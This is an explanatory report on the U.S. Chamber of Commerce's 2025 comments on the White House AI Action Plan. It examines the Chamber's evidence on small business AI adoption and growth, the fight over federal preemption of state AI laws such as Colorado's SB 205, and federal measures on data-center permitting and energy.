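# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments for the 2025 AI Action Plan

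## What was the Chamber asked, and what case did its letter make?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest business lobby in the United States. On March 14, 2025, it published a letter to the White House commenting on the national AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing. The administration released the plan on July 23, 2025, and the Chamber said that many of its own principles were in it.

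The Chamber's members range from small firms and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The Chamber's technology policy arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), runs the annual survey of small businesses that supplies most of the letter's numbers. C_TEC's job is partly persuasion, since its mission, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, is to cover every business sector and communicate how technology "benefits everyone".

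### The consultation

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American "AI dominance", and it put three White House officials in charge of writing an action plan: the President's science adviser, the AI and crypto czar, and the National Security Advisor.

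The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas through a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency invites comments before it decides on policy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on February 6. Each person or institution could send one response, of at most 15 pages, by the end of March 15. Respondents also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text in the plan "without attribution", which makes their influence on the plan hard to trace.

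OSTP invited comments on any AI policy topic and listed many, including data centers, energy, regulation, privacy, workforce and export controls. But its notice had already set the plan's direction. One stated purpose of the plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" do not hamper private AI innovation, and the notice said Biden's order had hampered innovation in this way.

More than 8,700 comments had arrived by March 18, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. NITRD, the federal office that handled the responses, published 10,068 after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. Most came from private citizens. The think tank IFP sorted the published comments with AI tools for its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and counted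 721 from organizations such as the Chamber.

The finished plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain about 90 points, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Releases Comprehensive AI Action Plan* (2025). In the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), these are "recommended policy actions", mostly for named federal agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, is to study AI's effect on the labor market. None of them binds anyone until an agency or Congress acts on it.

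People debating the plan often refer to federal preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. They also often refer to light-touch regulation, which means making few new rules and relying on existing law and voluntary standards.

### The argument

Tom Quaadman, the Chamber's senior vice president for economic policy, wrote the letter, according to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*. The letter's web version, U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), includes the opening argument and its footnotes, and links to a PDF for the detailed recommendations.

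Quaadman began with growth, writing that AI could add 10-20% to the American economy over ten years. He wrote that small businesses were already benefiting. Their use of generative AI had "almost doubled to 40%" in a year, 98% used some form of AI tool, and adopters' sales and hiring were growing faster than other firms'. He warned that overregulation could cut these gains short, and argued that the federal government should therefore keep to "pro-growth action" by taking an inventory of existing law, looking for gaps and filling them in proportion to risk. He took this approach from a commission that the Chamber had set up, which reported in 2023. In the opening, he also recalled the Chamber's 2023 request to Senate leaders for an office for an assistant secretary of commerce to coordinate AI policy outside national security.

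Quaadman offered no data in this opening for the claim that overregulation would stop the gains. He quoted Vice President JD Vance, who told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that a new industrial revolution would never happen if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He also repeated Vance's call for an "open regulatory environment" and his warning that excessive rules "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Quaadman agreed with the goals of AI policy in Executive Order 14179 (human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security). He closed the opening with a passage from the first Trump administration on AI and American values.

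Lobbyists commonly quote officials back to themselves to show that a request fits what those officials already want. The quotes are weak evidence, since Vance was making a prediction and OSTP already shared it. They also show that the Chamber and the White House agreed on the danger of overregulation before Quaadman sent the letter.

### The small business figures

The adoption numbers come from the 2024 edition of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business*. Teneo Research conducted the online survey for C_TEC between June 21 and July 16, 2024, covering 1,100 businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Forty percent said they used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images on request), up from 23% in 2023, so Quaadman reported the figure correctly. If the 1,100 firms were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and chance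 would not explain a 17-point rise. The 40% figure is less certain than the increase, because an online survey may attract firms that are already comfortable with technology.

The 98% figure includes every firm that used at least one product on a list from C_TEC. The list included chatbots and image generators, but also search engines, email with a spam filter, mapping apps, smartphone cameras and music streaming. A bakery whose only AI is its Gmail spam filter counts toward the 98% but not the 40%, so both figures can be true. When C_TEC asked about specific generative products, the share using generative AI rose only from 40% to 42%, so few owners were using it without knowing.

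The 98% figure, then, measures how widely software makers have built AI into everyday products. It is poor evidence that small firms chose AI and profited from it. It is relevant to regulation, though, because a law that defined AI as broadly as C_TEC did would reach nearly every small business in the country.

The claim about faster growth is the weakest. C_TEC's main comparison sorts firms by how many technology platforms of any kind they use, including accounting software and social media. About 70% of firms with no more than one platform reported growth in sales, profits or staff between 2022 and 2023, compared with 80% to 89% of firms with six or more. C_TEC compared AI users with non-users only in eight states where Teneo had recruited extra respondents. Even if all 1,100 firms had been in those states, each state would have averaged fewer than 140 firms and perhaps 55 AI users. A percentage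 based on 55 firms can easily be off by ten points.

Even a firm correlation would not show that AI caused the growth. A business with rising sales has the money and staff to try new software, and a capable owner or a booming local market could lead to both growth and the use of new software. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the growth to AI. In mid-2024, 55% of the AI users had been using it for a year or less, so most of them started halfway through 2023 at the earliest, while the national growth charts compare 2022 with 2023. C_TEC also found the same gap between heavy and light technology users for 2020 to 2021, which generative AI can hardly have caused, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022.

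In June 2025, three months after the letter, C_TEC repeated its survey with a much larger sample of 3,870 firms, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber's Latest Empowering Small Business Report Shows Majority of Businesses* reports that 58% said they used generative AI, so adoption had clearly kept climbing. A separate Chamber summary reports that 44% said they used AI chatbots. The Chamber also announced that 82% of the firms using AI had added staff over the past year, which is less impressive given that about 70% of even the least technological firms in the 2024 edition said their workforce had grown.

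### The growth forecast

Quaadman attributed the 10-20% to "recent studies", but his footnote cites only a July 2024 article by Joe Seydl and Jonathan Linden for J.P. Morgan Private Bank. Chase also publishes the article as *How AI can boost productivity and jump start growth*. That copy was last edited in September 2025, but its chart of forecasts still uses data from June 2024. Seydl and Linden themselves estimate an 8% to 9% increase in GDP over a decade, which is below the Chamber's range. They call their estimate "a little more tempered" than the 15% Goldman Sachs projected, and also report a far lower figure from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

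| Forecast | Added to U.S. GDP after ten years | Roughly equal to extra growth per year of |
|---|---|---|
| The Chamber's letter | 10-20% | 1.0-1.8 points |
| Goldman Sachs | 15% | 1.4 points |
| Seydl and Linden | 8-9% | 0.8-0.9 points |
| Acemoglu | 1-1.5% | 0.1-0.15 points |

The article also gives a figure within the Chamber's range, a 17.5% gain in productivity, but over twenty years. Seydl and Linden assumed that AI would replace 15% of American jobs, half of those that the International Monetary Fund considers vulnerable. If 85 workers produce what 100 did before, output per worker rises by about 17.6% (1 divided by 0.85), close to their result. The gain comes from needing fewer people for the same work, and they expect that policymakers will have to pay for job training and help displaced workers. None of this appears in the letter's opening, which links AI with hiring.

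*Forecasts of AI growth extended*, a 2025 collection of estimates, supports the Chamber's range better than the Chamber's own footnote does. It includes a 2023 scenario by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI raises productivity by 18% over ten years and lifts the growth rate after that. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much work AI can profitably take over, and how soon. MIT Sloan explains that Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. All these forecasts date from 2023 or 2024, so none reflects later AI systems.

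Seydl and Linden also disagree with C_TEC about adoption. They estimated that about 4% of American companies had adopted AI, and thought the share would have to reach 50% or more before AI affected the whole economy. By C_TEC's count, small businesses were already most of the way to 50%. The two figures cover different sets of firms and probably use different definitions of adoption, but Quaadman took the high adoption figure from C_TEC and the growth forecast from Seydl and Linden, who thought adoption had barely begun.

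### Does regulation hold small firms back?

None of these forecasts estimates how much a given rule would reduce growth. The Chamber's best evidence on this was in its own 2024 survey, which Quaadman left out of the opening. C_TEC asked firms that did not use AI why not. The most common answers, at 31% each, were that they did not see how it would help and that they did not know enough about it. Legal or compliance worries came next at 25%, up from 20% the year before. So regulation is a growing concern for these firms, but not the main obstacle. Seydl and Linden likewise list legal and regulatory issues as one of several headwinds, alongside chip supply, electricity for data centers and the difficulty of finding good uses for the technology.

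Of the firms that used AI, 78% told C_TEC that limiting their access to it would slow their growth. This is unsurprising, and the question has little to do with the state laws that C_TEC went on to describe. Those laws may require a business to tell customers when it uses AI, assess the risks of its tools, explain how they affect customers, and keep a human in charge of important decisions. When asked about such duties, 30% of owners said they were very well prepared, and 86% expected some difficulty complying. The introduction to *Empowering Small Business* describes the 86% as owners who say that proposed regulations "would harm their ability to grow", but difficulty complying, though a burden, does not necessarily limit growth.

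### The recommendations

Government Technology listed the letter's eleven main recommendations by heading. Nine repeat headings from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which the Chamber wrote with more than 50 member companies. Quaadman wrote that the Chamber had updated those principles in 2025, though his footnote cites the 2019 release. The explanations for the first nine recommendations in the list below come from the principles, so the letter's wording may differ.

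1. Trustworthy AI as a partnership: governments should work with companies, universities and civil society through voluntary processes.
2. Risk-based governance: high-risk uses should get closer scrutiny than uses unlikely to harm anyone.
3. Research and development: governments should fund basic research and work with leading firms.
4. An AI-ready workforce: workers need training, and the country should attract talent from abroad.
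5. Open government data: agencies should release more data in machine-readable form.
6. Privacy: rules should protect consumers and still let firms collect and process data for AI.
7. Intellectual property: governments should enforce it, and should not make companies hand over source code or algorithms.
8. Cross-border data flows: countries should not require companies to store data locally.
9. International standards: industry should lead in writing them, and their use should be voluntary wherever possible.
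10. Benefits for small and medium-sized businesses, which had no heading of their own in 2019.
11. Use of AI in cyber defense, also new as a heading.

Quaadman also called for more consistency in a fragmented policy landscape, support for open-source AI, and adherence to the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation*, in which the law firm Fisher Phillips sorted the submissions for employers, listed the Chamber among the groups favoring rules for AI's uses rather than its development, and among those favoring federal money for worker training, but not among those pushing for federal preemption. None of the letter's eleven headings mentions preemption, energy, or data centers, although OSTP had asked about energy and data centers by name.

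## What did the Chamber want on AI regulation and state laws, and what did it get?

The Chamber wanted the federal government to rely mostly on existing law, to write new AI rules only where that law leaves a gap, and to stop states from writing their own. The Action Plan came close to this on federal rules, but on state laws it proposed only to pressure states through federal funding. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and as of December 2026 Congress has not passed a law that overrides them.

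### The method from 2023

In the letter, Quaadman used the method of a 2023 commission chaired by two former members of Congress, Democrat John Delaney and Republican Mike Ferguson. The method is to list existing laws, find the gaps, and fill them according to risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls this a risk-based approach.

A bank that uses AI to turn down loan applicants, for example, must already obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires the bank to give its reasons. Under the Chamber's method, a separate AI lending law would be unnecessary. Fake sexual images of real people were closer to a real gap in existing law, so the Chamber's technology priorities for 2025 urged Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Congress passed it that spring.

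The Chamber used existing law as a reason not to write new rules, but it also asked the government to loosen some of that law. In its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence*, sent in October 2025, the Chamber complained that lenders can't easily give specific reasons for the outputs of complex AI models. It asked for an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models if they had internal controls. The Chamber said that lenders would still meet existing transparency requirements.

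Journalists in 2023 treated the commission's report as a call for regulation, which was unusual for a business lobby. The commission had warned that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy. Two years later the Chamber quoted Vance on the dangers of overregulation. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the three steps are the same. A promise to fill gaps sounded like support for new rules in 2023, but in 2025, with a White House hostile to regulation and many state bills pending, the Chamber used the same steps mainly to argue for restraint.

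The Chamber's position changed more clearly within 2025. Its priorities for the year, written before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, said only that Congress "can" preempt state AI laws. By October, the Chamber said it "strongly supports" preemption. In March, Quaadman had called for adherence to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework. In October, the Chamber wanted the agency to revise the framework to fit the Action Plan, and complained that state legislators were increasingly citing the voluntary framework as a regulatory baseline.

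The Chamber also wanted one official to coordinate AI policy, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology that it had proposed in 2023. The post fits the Chamber's approach of having each agency apply its existing law to AI, since agencies working separately may contradict one another. The Action Plan doesn't include the post, but it assigns a council of agencies' chief AI officers the narrower task of coordinating the government's own use of AI. In October the Chamber was still asking for "centralized coordination mechanisms".

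### The case against a state patchwork

The October comment is a better guide to the Chamber's case on preemption than the letter, because none of the letter's eleven headings mentions preemption. On September 26, OSTP (2025) had asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. The Chamber's response, signed by C_TEC executive director Michael Richards, began with state laws instead.

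Richards argued that differing state laws hurt small businesses most, and called the burden "a tax on Main Street businesses". A firm that sells online may have customers in many states and may have to follow each state's AI laws. Finding out what a law requires can cost a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand, so the small firm pays far more per sale.

The reasoning is plausible, but Richards had little evidence of actual costs. He cited the Chamber's small business survey, in which most owners expected other states' laws to raise their costs. He also cited the more than 1,100 state AI bills introduced in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills, of which states enacted only 131, or about one in nine. That is still a lot of new law for one year, but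 the count doesn't show how many of the 131 affect an ordinary small business.

Richards made an exception for insurance, where he accepted a role for state regulators. He was less clear about what the single national standard should contain. In its 2025 priorities, the Chamber asked Congress for a national privacy law modeled on the one in Texas, with "strong preemption". In its 2026 priorities, it made the same request with Virginia's law as the model (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The October comment includes no model law for AI. If Congress preempted state AI laws and otherwise relied on existing law, as the Chamber prefers, the national standard could contain very little.

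### Colorado's SB 205

Richards's main example was SB 205, a broad AI law that Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. It placed a duty of reasonable care on the developers of these systems and on deployers, the businesses that use them, and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

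An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to assess whether the rankings disadvantaged older applicants or women. It would also have had to tell applicants about the system, explain rejections and offer an appeal. SB 205 exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments, as long as they didn't train the system on their own data. Richards didn't mention this exemption, though it weakens his argument about small businesses. Small firms would still have had to notify applicants and handle appeals.

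Richards also objected to the law's standard for discrimination. SB 205 covered unlawful disparate impact, where a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Richards wanted claimants to prove intent and show that the AI model had used information about a protected class, such as race. He argued that statistical gaps can have innocent causes, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage useful AI. Polis raised a similar concern when he signed the bill, writing that anti-discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct.

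But the Supreme Court had recognized disparate impact in employment cases in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. An intent test is also hard to apply to software. A model trained on past hiring decisions can learn to reject applicants from certain zip codes, most of them Black, even though no one planned it and the data doesn't include race. Those applicants would probably lose under Richards's test.

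His economic evidence came from an estimate that Caitlin Hereford and colleagues at the Common Sense Institute, a free-market research group in Colorado, published in August 2025. Richards reported that SB 205 could mean up to 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less in economic output. He didn't say over what period, or how the group had reached the figures. Such an estimate depends on how much the law would slow the use of AI and how much that use would be worth. As with the growth forecasts in the letter, different assumptions can make the result many times larger or smaller.

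The two figures, losses of 40,000 jobs and $7 billion, are also probably one estimate expressed in two ways. Colorado has about three million jobs and an economy of roughly $550 billion, so each loss is a little over 1% of the total. The losses work out to $175,000 per job, close to the state's average output per job.

Nobody can check the forecast against results, because SB 205 never took effect. Colorado first delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments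 but still requires disclosure and recordkeeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's own legislature gave the Chamber's side much of what it wanted in the state. Federal pressure may have helped, since the Justice Department had also gone to court over SB 205. The law that replaced SB 205 does nothing about the patchwork of state laws, because Colorado still has its own AI law.

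### The moratorium and the Action Plan

In June 2025 the Chamber backed a quicker solution, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans had put into a budget bill. This form of preemption, which the Chamber called a "learning period", would have blocked state laws without putting a national standard in their place. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

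The White House released the Action Plan three weeks later. According to the plan, AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations" that waste the money, but the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. The plan doesn't define either term, and Richards would have called SB 205 burdensome, while its sponsors would have called it prudent.

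| Measure in the Action Plan | Direct effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| OSTP asks the public which federal rules hinder AI | None |
| Federal agencies revise or repeal such rules | None |
| Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI-related funds | The state may lose money, but its law stays in force |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) checks whether state AI laws interfere with its work | None, unless the FCC then tries to override a law and the courts agree |
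| The government reviews past investigations and orders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, for burdens on AI | None |

The first two measures resemble only half of the Chamber's inventory of existing law, because OSTP asked which rules to loosen but didn't ask which harms existing rules don't cover. Richards responded with a long list. He wanted regulators to stop requiring manual controls in self-driving vehicles that don't need a human driver, reduce the documentation banks need for low-risk AI models, and speed up the approval of AI software for government use. He also wanted agencies to have more money and technical staff to evaluate AI, an unusual request in a comment on deregulation.

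A funding condition is a much weaker check on state laws than preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and a court can stop the state from enforcing it. A funding condition affects only the state's budget, so the state can give up the money and keep its law, and every business there, including small firms, must still comply.

The government's power to withhold money also has limits. Agencies can add conditions to grants only where Congress has authorized it. The Supreme Court requires conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the funding, and not so harsh that a state has no real choice. The plan directs agencies to follow existing law.

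Only Congress can preempt state AI laws broadly, because federal agencies get their powers from Congress, and a president can direct the agencies but can't expand those powers. The FCC can override some state laws under the Communications Act, but that act covers communication by wire and radio, so it is a poor basis for overriding a state law on hiring software.

### Executive action and the courts

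President Trump went further than the plan on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money in a federal broadband program that doesn't go to building networks.

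In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) statement that day, C_TEC's Jordan Crenshaw praised the order but said it was essential for Congress to act "to make permanent" a consistent national policy. A later president can revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected more strongly, writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC said the FTC has no such authority either. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the theory behind the statement, which the December order had outlined, a state that makes a company alter an AI system's truthful outputs may be forcing the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC used Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example, but *Trump administration targets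 state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed that law. A policy statement can't settle the matter because it only explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts can disagree.

No court has yet ruled on this theory. Colorado replaced SB 205 before a judge could decide the cases that xAI and the Justice Department had brought. Elsewhere, xAI has been losing:

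- In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4, 2026, the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. xAI has appealed.
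- In California, a court refused to block a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

These are early rulings, and the companies could still win. But in Minnesota xAI relied on free speech, not preemption. Even a victory there would remove only one state's law. The case also concerns much the same kind of harm the Chamber identified in 2025 as a gap worth filling.

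### The argument for state authority

Opponents of preemption include consumer groups such as Public Citizen, privacy groups such as EPIC, and many state legislators. The Verge Today's *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI* reports that 280 state lawmakers oppose a plan to add preemption to a must-pass bill. They argue that freezing state action would stifle "innovation in policy design" when the country most needs it. Critics also point out that Congress has passed no broad AI law, so preemption now would remove state protections with only a promise of federal ones.

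The Chamber replies that existing laws, including those against fraud and discrimination, already apply to AI. In its 2025 priorities, it asks Congress to fund their enforcement. This is a good answer when victims can see what happened to them, but a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that an employer used AI is unlikely to sue over it. SB 205's disclosure rules were meant to solve that problem.

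The Chamber's own proposals also support the case for letting states go first. It wants Congress to base a national privacy law on those already passed in Texas or Virginia. Many states had also banned fake sexual images before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Chamber can fairly answer that state experiments should end at some point and that a national market eventually needs common rules. On AI, the two sides disagree mainly about whether Congress should write those rules before or after it displaces the states' laws.

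### Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is a set of recommendations and does not itself preempt any state law. Its proposals would leave in place state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. House Republican leaders supported the framework immediately, ArcaMax reports. Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, welcomed it as a way to "prevent a 50-state patchwork" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), while EPIC called it "light on protection".

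The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

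Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers that train the very largest models, those using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that changes this to "floor preemption", meaning the federal rules would be a minimum, as with the federal minimum wage, and states could keep laws that protect people more. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

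Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That makes a federal minimum standard, which states could exceed, more likely than the broad preemption of state laws the Chamber asked for. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Even the July version would have done little for the small businesses in the Chamber's argument. It would have kept state rules for deployers and users of AI, and few small businesses train their own AI models. A staffing agency in Denver that screens applicants with AI would still have to follow Colorado's new law.

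## What did the Chamber want on energy and data centers, and what did it get?

The Chamber wanted more electricity, faster federal permits, and government support for computing capacity and data. The Action Plan included most of this and went further on data centers than anything the Chamber is known to have requested by then. Federal agencies have since loosened environmental review. But much of the opposition to data centers is local, and in November 2026 voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict them.

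### The Chamber's requests

The letter's headings don't mention energy or data centers, so the best evidence of what the Chamber wanted comes from its other documents of the time. In its technology priorities for 2025, the Chamber wrote that AI needs "high-quality data and computing capacity". It promised to keep supporting the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public program that gives researchers shared access to computers, data and AI models. It also asked Congress to open more government data for research, a subject that has a heading in the letter. On energy, it said only that the country must be able to meet growing demand for electricity. It asked for faster permitting only for communications infrastructure.

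The Chamber and six other groups, including the main lobbies for oil and gas, nuclear power and clean energy, commissioned a forecast of that demand, S&P Global's *U.S. National Power Demand Study* (2025), dated March 7. Electricity demand could rise 35-50% by 2040, or about 2% to 3% a year, after two decades of almost no growth, according to the American Clean Power Association's *One Pager* on the study. Several of the groups represent companies that would sell the extra power.

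The Chamber made its most detailed request on permitting on March 27, 2025, two weeks after the letter, in comments it sent with 28 other associations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The comments were on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before they act. A project with serious effects needs a full environmental impact statement, and one with uncertain effects needs a shorter assessment. An agency can skip both if the project falls under a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally does little harm.

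The coalition wanted agencies to create more exclusions and use one another's, meet the deadlines Congress set in 2023 (two years for a statement and one for an assessment), and stop studying remote or speculative effects. It also asked for enough staff to do the reviews. The comments don't mention data centers, and no technology trade group signed them. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USCC Support for Energy Permitting Reform Act* (2024) had already listed AI among the reasons that energy demand was rising.

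### Why permits matter to AI

Before a data center can run, its developer needs a site with the right zoning, building permits, a connection to the grid and, in many designs, water for cooling. Most data centers also have backup generators, which may need an air permit. The grid connection tends to take longest. The utility has to study whether its lines can carry the new load and, if they can't, build new ones.

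DataBank, a data center company, is building a campus on nearly 300 acres outside Dallas. The first phase includes a 400-megawatt substation, according to a University of Florida article. At full capacity all year, it would deliver enough electricity for more than 300,000 average American homes. The article also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a data center on a new site takes two to three years to develop, while the grid studies and upgrades usually take four to eight. A finished building could therefore go years without full power.

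Environmental review explains only part of the delay. NEPA applies to federal actions, so a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit usually doesn't require a review. NEPA matters when a developer wants to build on federal land or fill in wetlands, or when the power supply depends on a new gas pipeline or a transmission line across federal land. These reviews can be slow. The coalition cited a lawsuit by Signal Peak Energy, a coal company, which alleged that an agency had spent about three and a half years on an environmental impact statement due in two. Faster reviews would help get some power plants and transmission lines built, but they wouldn't do much for a developer waiting for the local utility to upgrade a substation.

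### The Action Plan's measures

On the day the White House released the plan, President Trump signed an executive order on federal permitting for data centers, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

The plan's first permitting measure, in the text published by AGORA, is to create new categorical exclusions for "data center-related actions" that normally have no significant environmental effect. For example, an agency with an exclusion for short access roads could approve a road across its land to a data center without writing an environmental assessment. Under the plan, agencies are also to adopt one another's exclusions where possible, as the coalition had asked.

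A second measure is wider use of FAST-41, a process that Congress created in 2015 for large infrastructure projects. The agencies reviewing a project agree on a joint timetable and post it on a public website, where the developer can see which agency is late. FAST-41 doesn't waive any of the reviews.

The plan also proposes exploring a nationwide permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which requires developers to get permission before filling wetlands or streams. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of projects in advance. The existing one for commercial buildings generally covers the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, a small area on a 300-acre campus. The White House wanted one that is large enough for a modern AI data center and doesn't require the developer to notify the Army Corps of Engineers before starting work. Without that notice, the Corps would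 have less chance to catch a harmful project in time.

The plan recommends keeping existing power plants open, sending more electricity through existing power lines, and finding ways for large customers to draw less power from the grid when supply is tight. A data center could do this by postponing some computing or switching to its own generators.

| Measure in the Action Plan | The Chamber's known requests before July 23, 2025 |
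|---|---|
| NEPA exclusions for data centers | Asked for more exclusions in general; the plan went further by creating them for data centers |
| Agencies borrow one another's exclusions | Asked for |
| FAST-41 for data centers and their power supply | Absent, though the coalition wanted firm deadlines and public tracking of reviews |
| Nationwide Section 404 permit for data centers | Absent |
| Federal land for data centers and power plants | Absent |
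| Grid measures | Asked for enough electricity, without these details |
| Support for the NAIRR | Asked for |
| Better access to government and scientific data | Asked for in general terms |

The NAIRR is one of the clearest matches between the Chamber's requests and the plan. The plan calls for a "lean and sustainable" operation to run it, and for more computing, models and data from technology companies. The request was also easy to grant. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank traces the program to a 2020 bill and says it has had bipartisan support ever since. He argues that without wider access to computing, a few large companies could become gatekeepers to AI. The Chamber was still asking the government to support the program in 2026.

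The Chamber and the White House differed on energy sources. The plan prioritizes "dispatchable" power, which operators can turn on when they need it, and names geothermal and nuclear energy as the technologies to embrace. It includes no support for wind or solar power. Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch called the plan a thinly veiled invitation to the fossil fuel industry, according to Utility Dive.

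On November 12, 2025, nearly four months after the plan, Knakmuhs (2025), a Chamber energy lawyer, presented the Chamber's twenty principles on electricity. *Principles Supporting Electricity Demand and Economic Growth* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) supports many of the plan's grid measures, but it also calls for using every available energy source, including wind and solar, and for keeping "technology-neutral" tax credits for clean energy. Congress had already cut back those credits for wind and solar in July. The principles came too late to show what the Chamber wanted from the plan, but they show that it wasn't simply repeating the administration's policy.

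### What the government has done

The government has made the most progress on NEPA, and much of that began before the plan. In February 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued an interim rule removing its NEPA regulations, which had guided agencies across the government. The coalition's March comments supported that rule. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on January 8, finalized the rule without changes. The law still applies, and each agency now follows its own procedures. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed new procedures in 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies backed them, including wider use of exclusions.

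On May 29, 2025, two months before the plan came out, the Supreme Court ruled 8-0 that courts should defer more to agencies on how far a NEPA review must go. The ruling gave the coalition part of what it had asked for on remote effects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed it as a check on the misuse of NEPA to block investment.

The use of federal land also predates the plan. In the spring of 2025, the Department of Energy asked companies to submit ideas by May 7 in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*. The department hoped construction would begin by the end of 2025 and the data centers would be running by the end of 2027. It had identified 16 possible sites, according to its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*.

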